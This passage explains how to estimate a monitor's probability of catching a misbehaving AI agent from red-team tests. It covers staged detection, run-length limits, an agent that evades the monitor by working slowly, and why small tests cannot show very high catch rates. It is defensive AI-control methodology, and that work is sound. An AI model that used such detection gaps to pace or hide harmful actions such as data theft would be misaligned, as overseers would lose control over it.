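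The longer statement is less convenient for a summary or a slide. If only one sentence fits, "The monitor stopped 44 of 60 attempted database thefts by a fast-working red team" is better, because it reports what happened and leaves the generalization to the reader.

### Decisions the estimate can inform

The estimate is most useful for comparing ways to monitor the same agent. In the two-stage example, with ten attempts a week and no general shutdown, the expected number of harms is 2.7. Adding 10 percentage points to the detection probability at each preparation step reduces it to 2.0, while adding them at each execution step reduces it to 2.2. The operators can choose between these options without knowing the number of attempts, because it multiplies both figures equally.

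They should check that the ranking still holds if the agent adapts, as it does here. If the agent can also work slowly, and the extra detection applies to both fast and slow work, the worst-case catch probability rises from 58.3% to 75.0% when the detection is added in preparation and to 72.2% when it is added in execution.

The operators can choose a limit on run length in the same way. A five-step limit, with everything wiped between sessions, would reduce the expected harms in the worked case from 2.7 to 1.7 a week. They would have to weigh this reduction against the honest work that needs more than five steps.

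The decision whether to deploy the agent at all, by contrast, depends on the absolute amount of harm. That amount depends on how often the agent attempts harm, how bad the harm is, whether it can be undone, and whether attempts succeed together. A 73% catch probability might be acceptable for rare, reversible mistakes but far too low for an attack on a hospital.

Tests of this size also can't show that a monitor's catch probability is very high. To keep the chance of any harm in ten independent attempts below 1% without a general shutdown, the monitor would have to catch 99.9% of them. Even if it caught all 60 of the red team's runs, its true miss rate could be about 5%, which would give a 40% chance of at least one harm in ten attempts.

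Much larger tests are sometimes practical. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that engineers completed one with thousands of trials for the software that protects the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain. The engineers could reasonably treat successive emergencies as independent because these were likely to be months apart. An operator running a thousand copies of one model in a week can't assume that its runs are independent.
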